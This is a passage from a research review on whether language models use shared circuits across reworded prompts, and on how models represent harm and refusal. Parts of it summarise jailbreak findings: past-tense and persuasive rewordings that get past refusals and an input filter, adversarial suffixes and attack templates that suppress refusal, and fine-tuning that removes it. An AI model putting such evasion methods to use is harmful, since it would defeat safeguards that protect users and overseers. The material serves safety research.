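f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m(G) is the output measure for the full model, m(C) is the same measure when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the corrupted prompt, and m(∅) is the measure when the whole model does. In the invented example, the full model scores 1.40 on the command and 0.60 when all its activations come from the corrupted prompt. A circuit that scored 1.24 would have a faithfulness of (1.24 − 0.60) / (1.40 − 0.60) = 0.8, a level that researchers commonly require.

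The ratio becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, Wu and colleagues measured an error (the distance of faithfulness from 1) of 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 for a larger one. Such extreme errors mostly came from prompts where the full model barely distinguished clean from corrupted input. This matters for grammatical variants because a conditional may barely change the refusal measure. A circuit could then look very unfaithful on conditionals just because there is little refusal to reproduce, so the raw difference m(G) − m(C) is also worth reporting.

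Faithfulness also depends on which edges count as part of the circuit. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, while others keep only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two methods on the edges that all their Pythia circuits shared. Keeping every outgoing edge gave accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model, while keeping only the selected edges gave 0.12 to 0.62. The looser method could hide a real difference between two forms because it includes edges that neither circuit contains.

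High faithfulness doesn't show that there is only one mechanism, either. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. The circuit from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits. So if researchers pooled all eight grammatical forms and found one faithful refusal circuit, they would learn little about whether the forms share a pathway, which is why they need to find a separate circuit for each form.

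### Edge overlap and its limits

The obvious next step is to compare the circuits' edges. Edge overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score equals 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The raw score is easy to misread, mainly because even two circuits for exactly the same prompts seldom score close to 1.

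Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the same prompts and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits' average overlap was only 0.561. This is a demanding test because each resample leaves out about a third of the prompts. Even so, a researcher who found an overlap of 0.56 between commands and conditionals could not conclude anything from it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

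A comparison between forms needs an estimate of how much two circuits would overlap if the form stayed the same. One way to get it is to split the prompts of one form, such as commands, into two halves, find a circuit for each half, and measure their overlap. If the two command circuits overlap with each other no more than they do with the conditional circuits, the change of form has made no measurable difference. All the circuits must come from the same number of prompts, because smaller samples give noisier circuits.

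The comparison also needs a baseline, because two circuits will share some edges by chance. If each circuit contains a random share p of the model's edges, their expected overlap is about p / (2 − p), or 2.6 per cent for circuits with 5 per cent of the edges. This baseline may be too low, since some edges are useful for almost any task. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different wordings of a task overlapped more in models with fewer active weights, but for one of their tasks, overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose about as much. Circuits for an unrelated task therefore provide a fairer baseline than random edges.

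The two reference points, a floor and a ceiling, can reverse the conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found an overlap of 0.366 between copying circuits for words of different frequency, which on its own suggests that nearly two thirds of the edges differ. But circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped by only 0.385. On a scale from a random floor of roughly 0.014 to that ceiling of 0.385, the overlap between circuits for different frequencies is about 95 per cent of the way up.

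Differences in circuit size can also make overlap misleading. A circuit of 40 edges that lies inside a circuit of 80 has an overlap of only 0.5, even though the smaller circuit has no edges of its own. A weaker signal could produce this pattern if fewer edges passed the threshold for inclusion.

A graded comparison avoids the cut-off between included and excluded edges. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives every edge an importance score and computes the rank correlation between two sets of scores. He applied this to addition problems in Gemma-2 2B, sorted into 64 groups by the number of digits. When the threshold for calling two circuits equivalent was a correlation of 0.4, all the groups formed one family. Most of the separate families appeared as he raised the threshold from 0.58 to 0.79. So whether two variants count as using "the same circuit"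 can depend on the threshold the researcher chooses.

### Transfer

Transfer is a more direct test of function. A researcher finds a circuit on one variant and measures how well it works on another. Rai and colleagues define the shortfall when the circuit for variant i runs on variant j as:

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j)

The comparison is with variant j's own circuit, so a variant that is hard for every circuit does not count as a failure. Resampling the test prompts shows how much faithfulness varies by chance, and only shortfalls larger than that count.

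If the circuit found for each variant also works on the other, there is no functional reason to call them different pathways, even if they share few edges. If neither works on the other, the case for different pathways is strong. If only one does, one mechanism may include the other, the two may partly overlap, or the difference may simply reflect circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and tended to contain the edges of the circuits for common words.

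Bayat Makou and colleagues also used a finer test. They started with the edges that every circuit shared, added the edges found for only one frequency group, and measured the gain in accuracy on each group. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other groups divided by the gain on the group the edges came from. It ranged from 81 to 97 per cent, so edges that looked specialised improved accuracy on the other groups nearly as much, on average, as on their own.

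Finding no separate pathways would mean little if the method could never detect them, so the researchers built models that had them. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model whether to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall an answer memorised in training. Six models learned both rules and passed an independent check, in which disabling a group of attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and disabling a group of MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying.

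| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of the transferred circuit | about 1.00 | 0.577 |

Circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.141 at random, so the overlap between rules covers only about a tenth of the distance from that floor to the ceiling. Transfer efficiency between the rules was slightly below zero. These networks are real instances of the invented two-detector model, and the tests correctly identified them as such. They processed two prompts that differed in a single token through separate pathways, so a small change of wording can in principle select a different pathway. However, these were tiny models trained for the purpose, and the experiment doesn't establish that the same tests would find separate pathways that arose naturally in a large model.

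### Backup components

Disabling a component shows what it contributes only if no other component compensates for its loss. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found such compensation. In GPT-2, some attention heads stay mostly inactive until a researcher disables the heads that normally perform a task, and then they restore much of the lost performance. The general term for this compensation is the hydra effect.

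Backup components can make one pathway look like two. Suppose the one-detector model had a spare harm detector that took over when the main one was disabled, but only for commands. Disabling the main detector would then leave the command at 1.40 and lower the conditional from 0.92 to 0.12. A researcher might conclude that only conditionals use the main detector, although both forms normally do. Disabling whole groups of components reduces this risk, as does testing whether a circuit is sufficient as well as necessary.

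### More than one valid circuit

Even in a network without backup components, several circuits may explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit and found several that reproduced the same behaviour.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. They found one circuit, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Each circuit alone produced the right name every time, yet the two shared only 96 of 2,351 edges, or 4.1 per cent. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 2 per cent.

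This does not show that GPT-2 normally performs the task in two independent ways. The search deliberately looked for circuits with little overlap, and the full model may not rely on a subgraph that can do the task in isolation. When the researchers removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, even though most of the other circuit remained. Still, finding two such circuits for one task shows that low overlap does not prove there are two mechanisms. A circuit found on commands and another found on conditionals might be two of many circuits that would each serve both forms.

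Better data may not settle which circuit a model uses. Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates, which more prompts or better methods can improve, from cases where no amount of data would single out one circuit. For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct evidence of unstable estimates and of several equally good circuits, but could not establish whether the models also contain several independent pathways. Transfer tests are useful here because they test whether a circuit that works for one form also works for the other, even if that circuit isn't unique.

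Shared edges can also mislead, because two variants with nearly identical circuits could still use them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that an attention head can keep its general role while carrying different signals in different prompt templates. Their method also makes a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so it would miss a difference between two variants that use the same edge at different places in the prompt. This could matter for grammar, because a change of mood or voice moves words around.

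## Whether reworded versions of ordinary tasks share a circuit

Circuits are easiest to compare on tasks with one correct next word, because the output measure can be how much higher the model scores that word than a wrong one. Most of the evidence on rewording comes from a few such tasks. In subject–verb agreement, "The book on the table" should be followed by a singular verb. In indirect object identification, "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" should be followed by "Anna". In entity binding, "The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the" should be followed by "pen".

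If rewording changes the circuit even on tasks this simple, it would not be surprising if commands and questions used separate pathways. But the published results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from researchers defining "rewording" differently.

### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues report the sharpest difference. In GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, drawn from 15 sentence templates, each with a singular and a plural version. The circuits fell into two groups that had almost no edges in common, although circuits within the same group shared many. Noise in the individual circuits can't explain the low overlap between groups, because it would have lowered the overlap within them as well.

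Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, including indirect object identification. Their evidence on indirect object identification is weaker because, in GPT-2 small, they allowed circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, and these still missed the level of faithfulness they required elsewhere. They note that Gabriel Franco and co-authors had seen a similar dependence with another search method and proposed looking for one circuit per template instead of one per task.

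However, the agreement templates are different constructions, not rewordings of one sentence. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb belongs to "senators", so attention heads have to carry information about that noun forward from several words back. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb belongs to "parent", as in "the teachers the parent likes", and that noun is already at the last position. A model with a single rule for agreement would still need different connections for these two prompts, which could account for part of the split.

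Wu and colleagues tested transfer between these two prompts, whose circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. The score was the probability of correct verbs minus the probability of incorrect ones. On the prompt about the parent, the full model scored 0.12, the prompt's own circuit 0.07 and the circuit from the other prompt −0.22. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transferred circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. But it may simply have done nothing, which would still be a failure to transfer, though a less alarming one. In this test, everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that contributed nothing would leave the score at the corrupted prompt's level, probably below zero.

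They also asked whether sparse training would merge the circuits. Sparse training sets most of a model's weights to zero, which tends to make circuits smaller. They used small code models that other researchers had released. One task was to close a quoted string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the templates placed the string in print statements, loops, function calls and so on. Another task was to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in Python.

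Sparsity did not merge the circuits for different templates. On the quotation-mark task, the average overlap between templates was 0.37 in a dense model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in overall performance. On the "else" task, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as more weights were zero, but only from 0.31 to 0.34 on quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 on "else". Random circuits of this size would have an overlap of only 0.03, so the templates still shared a good deal of their circuitry.

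### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues ran a broader test that measured the circuits' function as well as their overlap. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. They paired variants that differed in exactly one respect, found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, and tested it on 200 prompts from the other variant. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, and every circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's edges. They typically counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded about 5.6 percentage points.

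| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms, and none of them involves a change in grammar. In three, labels such as "Person X" replaced the names. In one, a prompt with three people was paired with a prompt that had an extra filler sentence. In the other three, the prompts asked about different positions in a list of eight boxes. Rai and colleagues classify box position as "syntax", but asking about the eighth box instead of the first doesn't change the grammar. It still had a large effect in Qwen2.5 7B, where the first box's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, compared with 0.93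 for the eighth box's own circuit.

The 86 pairs that transferred one way are harder to interpret. Their mechanisms may partly overlap, but a transfer can also fail because a circuit is weak everywhere, even on its own prompts. For example, one pair of entity-binding variants differs only in whether commas or full stops separate the items. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for full stops had a faithfulness of 0.45 on its own prompts and 0.53 on the prompts with commas. The transfer still failed because the circuit for commas reached 1.10 on the prompts with commas. This looks more like a poor circuit than a separate mechanism for punctuation. An unknown share of the 86 pairs may have the same explanation.

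### Grammar on its own

Nine of the 136 pairs change the sentence structure in indirect object identification. Rai and colleagues compared three variants in each of the three models: active sentences that name the recipient first, active sentences that name the giver first, and passive sentences. Their figures imply that two of the nine pairs transferred both ways and seven transferred only one way.

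Weak circuits also affect the results here. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for recipient-first sentences scored 0.59 on its own prompts and 0.52 on giver-first prompts. Its score dropped only a little, but it failed the test because the giver-first circuit scored 0.85 on those prompts. The giver-first circuit also scored 0.85 on passive sentences, where the passive circuit scored only 0.52.

Rai and colleagues repeated this comparison in GPT-2 small by patching edges directly instead of estimating their effects, which gave much better circuits and a clearer difference. The circuit for recipient-first sentences scored 0.87 on those sentences but 0.60 on passives, and the passive circuit scored 1.02 on passives but 0.61 on recipient-first sentences. By the usual standard, both transfers failed. Yet the passive circuit worked almost perfectly on active sentences that name the giver first (0.98),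 and the circuit for those sentences worked on passives (0.97). Since the passive circuit transfers to one kind of active sentence but not the other, voice alone cannot explain the difference between the circuits.

The passive variant is also not a true paraphrase. Rai and colleagues describe the roles of giver and recipient as unchanged, but their printed example works like "Tom was given a book by", with Anna as the answer. Anna gives the book in this sentence, but she received it in the active one. The task is still the same, because the model can complete both sentences by naming the person who appears only once.

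Edge overlap is consistent with mostly shared circuits. It averaged 0.53 to 0.60 for these changes of sentence structure, depending on the model, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same data and 0.026 for random circuits. The averages may slightly overstate the overlap between variants, because they probably include a pooled set of active sentences, which shares its prompts with two of the variants and so overlaps more with them. Given the lowest and highest overlaps that Rai and colleagues report, the averages are too low to come from three pairs alone. Even the lowest overlap for any single pair, 0.46, is much closer to 0.58 than to 0.026.

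Addition provides the cleanest paraphrases, though only for Llama-3.1 8B. Three of the variants ask for the same kind of sum in different words, such as "the addition of" and "the sum of". Each phrasing's circuit worked as well on the other phrasings as on its own phrasing, with a faithfulness between 0.96 and 1.03.

### Paraphrased instructions in chat models

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and was not trained to follow instructions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged texts, for instance by rating a sentence's grammar or a review's sentiment from 1 to 5. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, a circuit of at most 200 edges recovered nearly all the difference between a good and a bad rating.

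The researchers then reworded the instructions and searched for the circuits again. The new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other, so paraphrasing the instructions made almost no measurable difference in these models. The overlap fell noticeably only when the researchers renamed the prompt's field labels, the short headings that mark its parts.

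Changing the requested answer format mattered more. Gemma-3 12B rated two descriptions of the same scene 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To find out where the difference arises, Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits for ratings with those for yes-or-no answers. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for the grammar task, three were in both, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. They propose that a shared core in the middle and later layers forms the judgement, and that separate branches near the end turn it into a number or a word.

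Their intervention supports this account in some models more than in others. They took the shared components' activations from a prompt that had earned a high rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that the model had not answered positively. In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed the answer to a positive one in 66 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. In Llama-3.1 8B it did so in at most 25 per cent of cases, and in Gemma-3 27B it worked well on only one of five tasks. Inserting activations from yes-or-no prompts into rating prompts rarely raised a rating to 4 or 5 in any model. Evidently, two formats can use the same components even when the signals in those components are not interchangeable.

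### When a paraphrase gives the better circuit

A circuit found from a single prompt can also reproduce the model's performance on that prompt poorly. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one input. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, these query circuits recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on prompts about givers and recipients. A circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent.

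For one of these prompts, the search on the prompt itself did not find a faithful circuit, but searches on randomly chosen paraphrases found small circuits that worked on the original. Wu and Barez attribute this to how edges are scored. Gradients from a single prompt are noisy, and scoring each edge separately ignores how edges act together. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

This is a single case, and trying several paraphrases gives more chances to succeed. Still, circuits that work across paraphrases are what one would expect if the model processes them similarly. The failed search is also a reason for caution about comparisons that use one prompt per form. If a circuit found using a command fails on the matching question, the researcher should first check that it works on the command.

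### Why the studies disagree

How much a circuit changes depends mostly on the kind of rewording. Circuits stayed largely the same when researchers rephrased a sum or paraphrased an instruction. They changed more when the model had to find the relevant word at a different position, handle labels instead of names, or produce a different kind of answer. The agreement templates all test the same grammatical rule, but they belong with the larger changes because they differ in the position of the noun that determines agreement.

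The choice of measure also matters. The table compares four prompt changes in Llama-3.1 8B, using results from Rai and colleagues. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the original prompts and the second is for the changed prompts.

| What changes | Edge overlap | Faithfulness of the circuit from the other form | Faithfulness of the form's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrasing of a written sum | 0.51 to 0.56 | 0.96 to 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
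| A written question replaces "10 + 50 =" | 0.35 | 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.93 and 0.97 |
| Letters replace names | 0.38 | 0.79 and 0.78 | 0.90 and 0.92 |
| The eighth box replaces the first | 0.45 | 0.79 and 0.52 | 0.97 and 0.91 |

The circuits for a sum written in symbols and the same sum written as a question have the lowest overlap in the table, but each can do the other's task almost as well. The circuits for the first and eighth boxes share more edges but transfer much worse. Ranking these changes by overlap alone would put them in the wrong order. Overlap also doesn't separate the outcomes well across all 136 pairs. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

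A circuit with 5 per cent of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B has around 50,000 edges, but size alone does not explain these transfers. The addition circuit failed completely on the questions about boxes, so its success on other phrasings must depend on something that additions have in common.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. In indirect object identification, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways in GPT-2 small, compared with one in Llama-3.1 8B and two in Qwen2.5 7B. These differences are too small to support a trend. Overlap may even decrease with size. In the two largest models that Feldhus and colleagues tested, circuits for different tasks overlapped less in their edges, though they used largely the same components. The selected edges also varied more between halves of the same data. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to several equivalent routes through the larger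 models. If they are right, low edge overlap in a large model could occur even if every wording can use the same routes.

### Whether a task has one complete circuit

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. People can express a task in endlessly many ways, and if each way can engage a different circuit, no finite set of prompts will reveal them all. Wu and colleagues add that intervening on a circuit found with known templates may not work for unfamiliar templates. They list refusal among the behaviours that researchers try to control through such interventions.

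The warning about interventions is sound. It would hold even if every template used the same components, because a weaker signal on a new template could also make an intervention fail. The claim about complete circuits needs more support. It holds only if new templates keep bringing in new circuits, but the 15 agreement templates in GPT-2 small produced only two clear groups. If most further templates joined one of those groups, a moderate number of prompts could cover nearly all templates.

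A circuit can also be complete without being simple. Rai and colleagues' pooled circuit for arithmetic and boxes worked on both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other. Similarly, a large circuit might reproduce a model's behaviour on every common wording but contain several mechanisms, so it would not give researchers the single compact explanation they hoped for.

Near-zero edge overlap does not establish Wu and colleagues' further claim that a model with separate circuits for separate templates uses redundant algorithms, with a different procedure for each template. The same procedure needs different connections when its input is at a different position, and that position varies across the agreement prompts. Stronger evidence would come from prompts that vary the deciding noun's position and the grammatical construction one at a time.

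They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Researchers could then determine whether two prompts make the same request by measuring the model's internals instead of relying on human judgment. The difficulty is deciding how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In Sun's work on addition, the number of separate families depended on the chosen threshold, so what counts as one task would also depend on that choice.

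### From next-word tasks to refusal

None of these experiments turns a command into a question while keeping the expected answer fixed. The closest one changes "10 + 50 =" to a written question, and the circuits transferred well. This shows that a large change in surface form can leave the mechanism in place, but a sum has the same short answer however the question is phrased.

Circuit sharing should be more likely in chat models than in GPT-2 small, because the chat template ends every prompt with the same tokens, whatever the grammar of the request. The agreement templates end at different points in a sentence, so the final position requires different computation in each. With a fixed ending, the last stage of a refusal decision can at least start from the same tokens for a command and a conditional. The stable circuits for paraphrased rating instructions, which came from instruction-tuned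 models, are therefore a better guide to refusal than the split in GPT-2 small.

Rating a text is still different from refusing a request. Feldhus and colleagues reworded the rating instruction but not the text being rated. Turning a harmful command into a question, however, changes the text whose harm the model has to recognise. A closer test would keep the rating instruction fixed and change the grammar of the text.

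In most of these experiments, the models also gave the right answer in every form. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, got at least 99.6 per cent of the sums right in all three phrasings. Comparing circuits in these cases means comparing how a model produces the same behaviour from two wordings. With refusal, the behaviour differs because the model declines the command and may answer the conditional, so poor transfer could just reflect a weaker signal.

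Training is another reason not to assume that refusal works the same way across wordings. Nearly every sentence in the pretraining data involves agreement, and the constructions vary, so pretraining favors a mechanism that handles all of them. Models learn refusal from far fewer examples, and in some datasets most of the requests are commands. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse using features found only in commands, even if it handles agreement and addition in much the same way however the prompt is worded.

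## Whether the model still recognises harm in a reworded request

When a model refuses a harmful command but answers the matching question, the question may not have registered as harmful. Or it may have registered as harmful without leading to a refusal, because the components that trigger refusal when harm is detected respond less to questions. Between these two cases, the question may register as harmful, but too weakly to reach the threshold for refusal.

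Refusal training in English carries over to other languages, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed in 2024 to models mapping the same concept in different languages to similar representations. They guessed that refusals learned in one tense do not carry over to another because different tenses "necessarily require distinct representations", but they did not examine any model's activations to check this.

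Their observations on OpenAI's o1 models are mixed evidence. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning included a note that the past-tense request might be harmful, but the model often answered because the request was about history. The model seems to have recognised the harm without refusing. However, rewording can evidently hide harm from a filter designed to detect it. OpenAI's separate filter on incoming requests blocked 78 per cent of the direct requests on average, but only 27 per cent of the past-tense ones.

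### A probe trained only on commands

Klerings and colleagues used a probe to test whether models still recognise harm in reworded requests. They built the probe from the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, using only the command form of 70 per cent of the prompts. They tested it on the remaining 30 per cent in all eight forms. If models represented harm differently in questions, a probe built from commands should have classified questions poorly.

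The probe subtracts the mean of all the training activations, m, before comparing anything. When the two classes are equally large, this makes the harmful average a and the benign average b exact opposites, so the score at each layer simplifies:

score = cos(h − m, a) − cos(h − m, b) = 2 cos(h − m, a)

The probe therefore measures how closely a prompt's activations align with one direction, which runs from benign commands to harmful ones.

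Accuracy stayed near 70 per cent in every form and was no higher on commands than on the others. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the representation of harm is stable across forms and that something else must cause the failure to refuse. If a change of form moved that representation to an unrelated part of the model's activations, accuracy would have fallen towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing, so the result counts against that idea but does not rule out smaller losses.

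One reason is that the test used only 60 prompts, 30 per cent of the 200, so an accuracy of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points either way. The researchers repeated the split in several cross-validation folds, which narrows the margin, but even a test on all 200 prompts would have a margin of about 6 points. Comparing the same prompts in every form makes the test more sensitive than these margins suggest, but it could still miss a moderate drop.

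A more serious limitation is that accuracy combines missed harmful requests with false alarms. Suppose the probe labels 21 of 30 harmful commands and 9 of 30 harmless commands as harmful. It is right on 42 of 60, or 70 per cent. If the conditional lowers every score, so that the probe labels only 15 harmful and 3 harmless prompts as harmful, it is still right on 42 of 60, but it now misses 15 harmful requests instead of 9.

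Gemma-2 2B's replies show that this can happen. If refusing a request counts as judging it harmful, and answering as judging it harmless, the model's accuracy is 87.5 per cent on commands and 84 per cent on conditionals, and it stays between 83 and 91 per cent across all eight forms. From accuracy alone, its refusals would hardly seem to depend on grammar, yet the model answers none of the harmful commands and 24 of the 100 harmful conditionals. Steady probe accuracy could hide the same kind of shift in how strongly the model registers harm. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts in each form would reveal it.

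The probe also misses information that the models evidently have. By the same calculation, when requests are phrased as commands, the models' refusals separate harmful from harmless ones with an accuracy of 82 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, 87 per cent in Apertus 8B and 90 per cent in Gemma-2 9B. The probe's accuracy is about 70 per cent, so it captures only part of what distinguishes the two sets. That part seems to remain when requests are reworded, but the rest might not.

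### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Averaging over all token positions may blur two separate signals. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the last token of the user's request mainly carries information about harm, while the last post-instruction token mainly carries information about whether the model will refuse.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each position and layer, they computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average each group of exceptions was closer to. At the last token of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, so accepted harmful requests were closer to refused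 harmful ones. At the last post-instruction token, they grouped by whether the model had refused them, so accepted harmful requests were closer to accepted harmless ones.

Subtracting the averages at each position gives a harm direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2 7B, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. Steering with either direction can still make a model refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layer, steering Llama-3 8B with the harm direction made it refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and steering with the refusal direction made it refuse 100 per cent. The harm direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

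To find out whether the harm and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" or "No", so recognising harm called for a "yes". They then steered the model along the harm or refusal direction on harmless requests, and against the harm or refusal direction on harmful ones.

| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
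|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Along the harm direction | Shifts to "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" |
| Along the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Intervening on the harm direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while intervening on the refusal direction mostly did not. This is stronger evidence than the grouping of activations.

The steering result may not hold in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran similar tests and found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. But in a stricter test that used vectors of matched length and compared them with random directions, the harm direction reversed no judgements in Llama and pushed its replies towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases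 the causal claim on Qwen alone.

Even if models represent harm and refusal separately, they may still fail to recognise harm in many of the requests they answer. Zhao and colleagues averaged the harm score at the last request token over all layers and counted a request as harmful if the average was above zero. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that scored above zero even though the model answered them.

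| Type of prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Request with a tuned adversarial suffix | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Request inside an attack template | 100 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Adversarial suffixes rarely hid the harm, so these attacks must work mainly by suppressing refusal. Results for plain requests were mixed, with Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B registering harm in only a little over half of the harmful requests they answered. Of these attacks, persuasive rewordings are the closest to a change of grammar because they rephrase the request itself, and between 25 and 58 per cent of them did not register as harmful. They also add arguments, so these rates may not apply to grammatical variants. The cut-off at zero is also a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best threshold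 could be different.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also found that harm-related signals remain active in the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3 even when an attack prompt gets past the model's refusal. They measured these signals along the refusal direction, so their result does not separate harm from refusal the way the two token positions do.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed. Post-training could therefore leave a model that represents harm the same way in every grammatical form but is more likely to refuse some forms than others.

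These experiments did not vary grammar, and differences in the last token would complicate applying the method to the eight forms. A command usually ends in a full stop or a word, while a question usually ends in a question mark. A harm direction derived from commands might fit questions poorly at that position just because the tokens differ. Averaging over positions, as Klerings and colleagues did, reduces this problem but mixes in information from the other tokens.

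### What refusal reads

A model may represent many things about a harmful request but use only some of them when it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 chat model uses the same moral information when it refuses a request as when it explicitly judges right and wrong.

The experiment used a form of activation patching on 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests at the attention heads that write to the token just before the reply, and measured how far the signals for refusal and moral judgement moved. Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the swap to k directions that separate moral from neutral text. The table shows the restricted swap's effect as a fraction of the full swap's effect.

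| Moral directions in the swap (k) | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on moral judgement kept growing as the swap included more directions, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three. About 76 per cent of what changed refusal lay outside all 16 moral directions. Swapping a single harm direction, which lies mostly outside the moral ones, produced 0.33 of the full effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal of harm and only slightly on the model's wider moral knowledge.

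The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but limited. A confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo-3 also refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests in a related test, so there was little refusal to study. The harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect, so most of what changes refusal between the paired requests remains unidentified. The experiment varied what the user asks for rather than the grammatical form, so it does not show that grammar explains the rest.

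The other three models in the study did not all follow the same pattern:

| Model | Evidence about what refusal reads |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Swapping moral directions had a similar effect on refusal (0.85) and judgement (0.79), so refusal seems to use broad moral information. |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The effect on refusal was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for harm alone. With 19 pairs, the study could not tell whether refusal uses as much moral information as judgement does. |
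| GPT-OSS 20B | The refusal direction aligned more with harm (cosine 0.49) than with the moral directions once harm was removed from them (0.13), but this is only a correlation. |

Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgements (0.73 compared with 0.75), but lowered Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.75 to 0.60. Refusal is therefore easier to separate from moral understanding in some models than in others.

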